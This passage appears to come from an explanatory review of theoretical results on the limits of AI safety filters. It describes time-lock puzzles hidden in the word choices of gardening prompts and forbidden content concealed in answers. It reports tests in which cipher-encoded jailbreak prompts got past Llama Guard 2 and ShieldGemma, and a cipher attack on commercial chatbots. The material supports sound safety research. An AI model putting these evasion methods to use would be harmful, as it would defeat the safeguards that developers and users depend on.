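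In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a conversation's history a defence needs to consider. They describe a conversation as a game in which only the attacker knows the purpose of the requests. Some requests are useful to answer after one series of messages but complete something harmful after another. A defence that checks only the current request has to treat both cases alike, so it can't both guarantee safety and help the harmless user. Checking any fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve the problem in general, because the relevant one may be older.

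A defence can instead keep a running summary of the conversation, which La Malfa and colleagues call a *watchman*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a watchman can prevent every harmful combination and still answer some harmless requests. The number of different summaries a watchman needs can grow exponentially. For example, if any combination of 20 earlier answers could matter, there are 2^20, or about a million, possibilities.

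Storing one of a million summaries takes only 20 binary digits, so memory need not be the main obstacle. Finding out which combinations are harmful can be harder, and may take exponentially many tests if a developer can only test them one by one. La Malfa and colleagues show that a defence can sometimes learn efficiently from labelled examples to tell harmful combinations from harmless ones, but proving that it is safe in every case can take much more information. The summary would also have to include every conversation and account the attacker uses.

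### Time-lock puzzles

Ball and colleagues base their proof on the filter being able to do less computation than the model it protects. Guard classifiers are usually much smaller than these models, because a large one would delay every answer and cost more to run. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a request behind a computation that the model has time to finish but the filter does not.

A *time-lock puzzle* is a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The setter then publishes n and a starting number r, and the solution is

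r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver squares r, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on, t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The setter knows p and q and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 3 and t is 10, so n is 77. The solver's ten squarings give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and finally 4. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60 and gets a remainder of 4. The setter then divides 3^4 = 81 by 77 and gets a remainder of 4, the same answer as the solver. With primes of 300 digits and t equal to a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the setter needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that solvers have no similar shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

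A filter could reject a prompt that contained a long, random-looking number, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary prompt. Suppose a program writes gardening requests by choosing at random between "suggest" and "recommend", "three" and "four", "shrubs" and "flowers", and "sunny" and "shady". Each choice uses one random binary digit, so "Suggest four shrubs for a shady garden" corresponds to 0101. If the digits come from a puzzle instead, the prompt still looks like an ordinary request. Anyone who knows how the program makes its choices can read the digits back.

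In real text, the possible words are rarely equally likely. If a word has a probability of 3/4, three of the four possible pairs of digits lead to it, and a reader can't tell which pair the program used. The method by Ball and colleagues carries the unused randomness over to the next choice, so the reader can recover the digits later. The prompt needs enough word choices to hold both the puzzle and the encrypted request.

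The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, uses the solution as a key to decrypt the request, and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the puzzle's digits from random ones, so it can't tell the disguised prompt from a real gardening question. The filter must either block many harmless questions or let the forbidden request through.

### What the theorem about prompts establishes

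Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for puzzles in the wording of gardening questions, which no ordinary chatbot is known to do. Their theorem states that for *any* model M and *any* sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, *there exist* a modified model M′ and a way to write disguised prompts for it. M′ responds to a disguised prompt as M would to the hidden request, and almost always treats harmless prompts as M does. If time-lock puzzles are secure, no filter that is much faster than M′ can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

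The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular chatbot has this weakness. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state this explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result more broadly, as proof that any safety system with less computing power than its model will always be vulnerable. The theorem supports that claim only for a filter that has to work with every possible model.

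Some filters do have to meet that standard. A regulator might require a filter on models whose weights it can't inspect, so it couldn't rule out that one of them has a hidden mode. The theorem matters less to a company that trained its own model and has good reason to think it has no hidden mode.

In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior". But they argue that flaws which once seemed contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through the Ethereum cryptocurrency system in 2016. This is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is.

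M′ also passes the decrypted request to M, so if M would refuse it, M′ would too. The theorem therefore shows a danger in relying on a filter to protect a model that would otherwise comply. It does not settle how well refusal training could work.

It is also unclear how much faster than the model the filter has to be. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take well under t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. For a model that takes 10^12 steps, that limit is a million times lower than t if ε is 0.5, but only about 16 times lower if ε is 0.9. These steps must happen one after another, so comparing the sizes of a guard classifier and its model isn't enough to tell whether the theorem applies.

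Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result for more powerful filters, including some that run for longer than the model. These versions assume a model that helps the attacker even more, either by sharing a secret key with the attacker or by publishing a key for attackers to use.

Another theorem covers filters that edit a prompt before passing it on. The attack survives if the edits are mild enough to preserve a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a defence that rewrites prompts thoroughly.

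### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

Ball and colleagues prove that filtering the output isn't always enough either, even though an output filter can examine the answer and may have more time. For any model and harmless prompt, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model hides forbidden content in the wording of ordinary-looking answers, using a time-lock puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the model takes to write an answer. The measure counts an answer as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals forbidden content. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

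This result depends on harm being hard to judge. The researchers note that if harm is easy to recognise, building an output filter is trivial. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that only has to recognise a plain statement that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers also choose the measure of harm along with the model, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular real-world harm is hard to detect.

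To recover the hidden answer, an attacker would have to do more computation than any efficient filter could, but would not need the secret key required by the encryption scheme that Glukhov and colleagues describe. Ball and colleagues also consider harm that becomes clear only when someone acts on an answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A filter might have to predict the plan's consequences to recognise the problem, though the theorem doesn't prove that this is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle.

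### Guard classifiers and encoded prompts

Ball and colleagues also tested two small guard classifiers, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion). They used 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, first unaltered and then in five encodings. The table shows the share of prompts each classifier let through.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 2 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
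| Unaltered | 34.37% | 79.49% |
| ASCII codes | 66.18% | 78.40% |
| Unicode codes | 78.40% | 87.97% |
| Morse code | 81.40% | 87.15% |
| Substitution alphabet | 81.49% | 91.98% |
| Caesar cipher | 88.06% | 91.89% |

Encoding the prompts with a Caesar cipher raised the number that got past Llama Guard from about 377 to 966. ShieldGemma had already let most of the unaltered prompts through, so encoding them made less difference.

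These figures count prompts that passed the filter, not harmful answers. In a separate test, the researchers took unaltered prompts and sent the ones that passed the filter to three models that other developers had retrained to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard then passed 59 to 67% of the answers, so both prompt and answer passed for about 20 to 23% of the original prompts. Some of those answers may have been harmless and correctly passed.

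The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit a guard that is less capable than the model it protects, but the theorem doesn't explain the result. A simple program can undo a Caesar cipher in almost no time by trying all 25 shifts. Llama Guard presumably failed because it hadn't learned to decode the cipher, and better training or a decoding step could fix that. Neither fix would work against a secure time-lock puzzle unless the filter also had more time to run.

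A related attack by Fairoze and colleagues worked on several commercial chatbots, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to Quanta Magazine, they put the request in a substitution cipher and told the model how to decode it. Unlike the disguised gardening question, such a prompt visibly contains a cipher and decoding instructions, so a filter can block it as suspicious without decoding it.

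### What remains possible

The main theorem about prompts doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that such a filter may not help much. If it is as capable as the model and trustworthy, a developer could use it in place of the model. If it isn't trustworthy, the developer has to make it safe, which is the original problem.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs at least as many resources as capability, along with access to the model's weights. This goes further than their proof, which covers only fast filters without that access. The proof doesn't show that equal resources would be enough, or that a safeguard inside the model must fail if it uses little compute. M′ has to decrypt the hidden request before it can answer, so a classifier that reads M′'s activations might detect the request at that point without solving the puzzle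 itself. Glukhov and colleagues also left such methods out of their proofs, though they doubted that anyone could guarantee the methods' reliability.

Developers can get firm guarantees by restricting what a system does, for instance by accepting only a fixed list of inputs. For AI agents, Amer and colleagues recommend controlling actions instead of predicting them from text. A monitor can stop any program that is about to delete a file, even though no filter can tell in advance, for every possible program, whether it will delete one. This always works if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. It doesn't help when a chatbot's answer is itself harmful, because the monitor would still have to judge the text.

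A filter without a guarantee can still have a low failure rate. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any text and the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, but those texts may almost never occur. For any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of all outputs. A filter that passed the permitted texts on this list and blocked everything else would never let a forbidden text through and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a filter exists, but the proof gives no general way to build it.

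Real filters let some forbidden texts through, and attackers look for them. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules for AI systems specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. If one use in a thousand came from an attacker and one in a hundred of those attempts succeeded, a service with ten million uses a day would give about 100 forbidden answers a day, even if its filter made no mistakes with anyone else.
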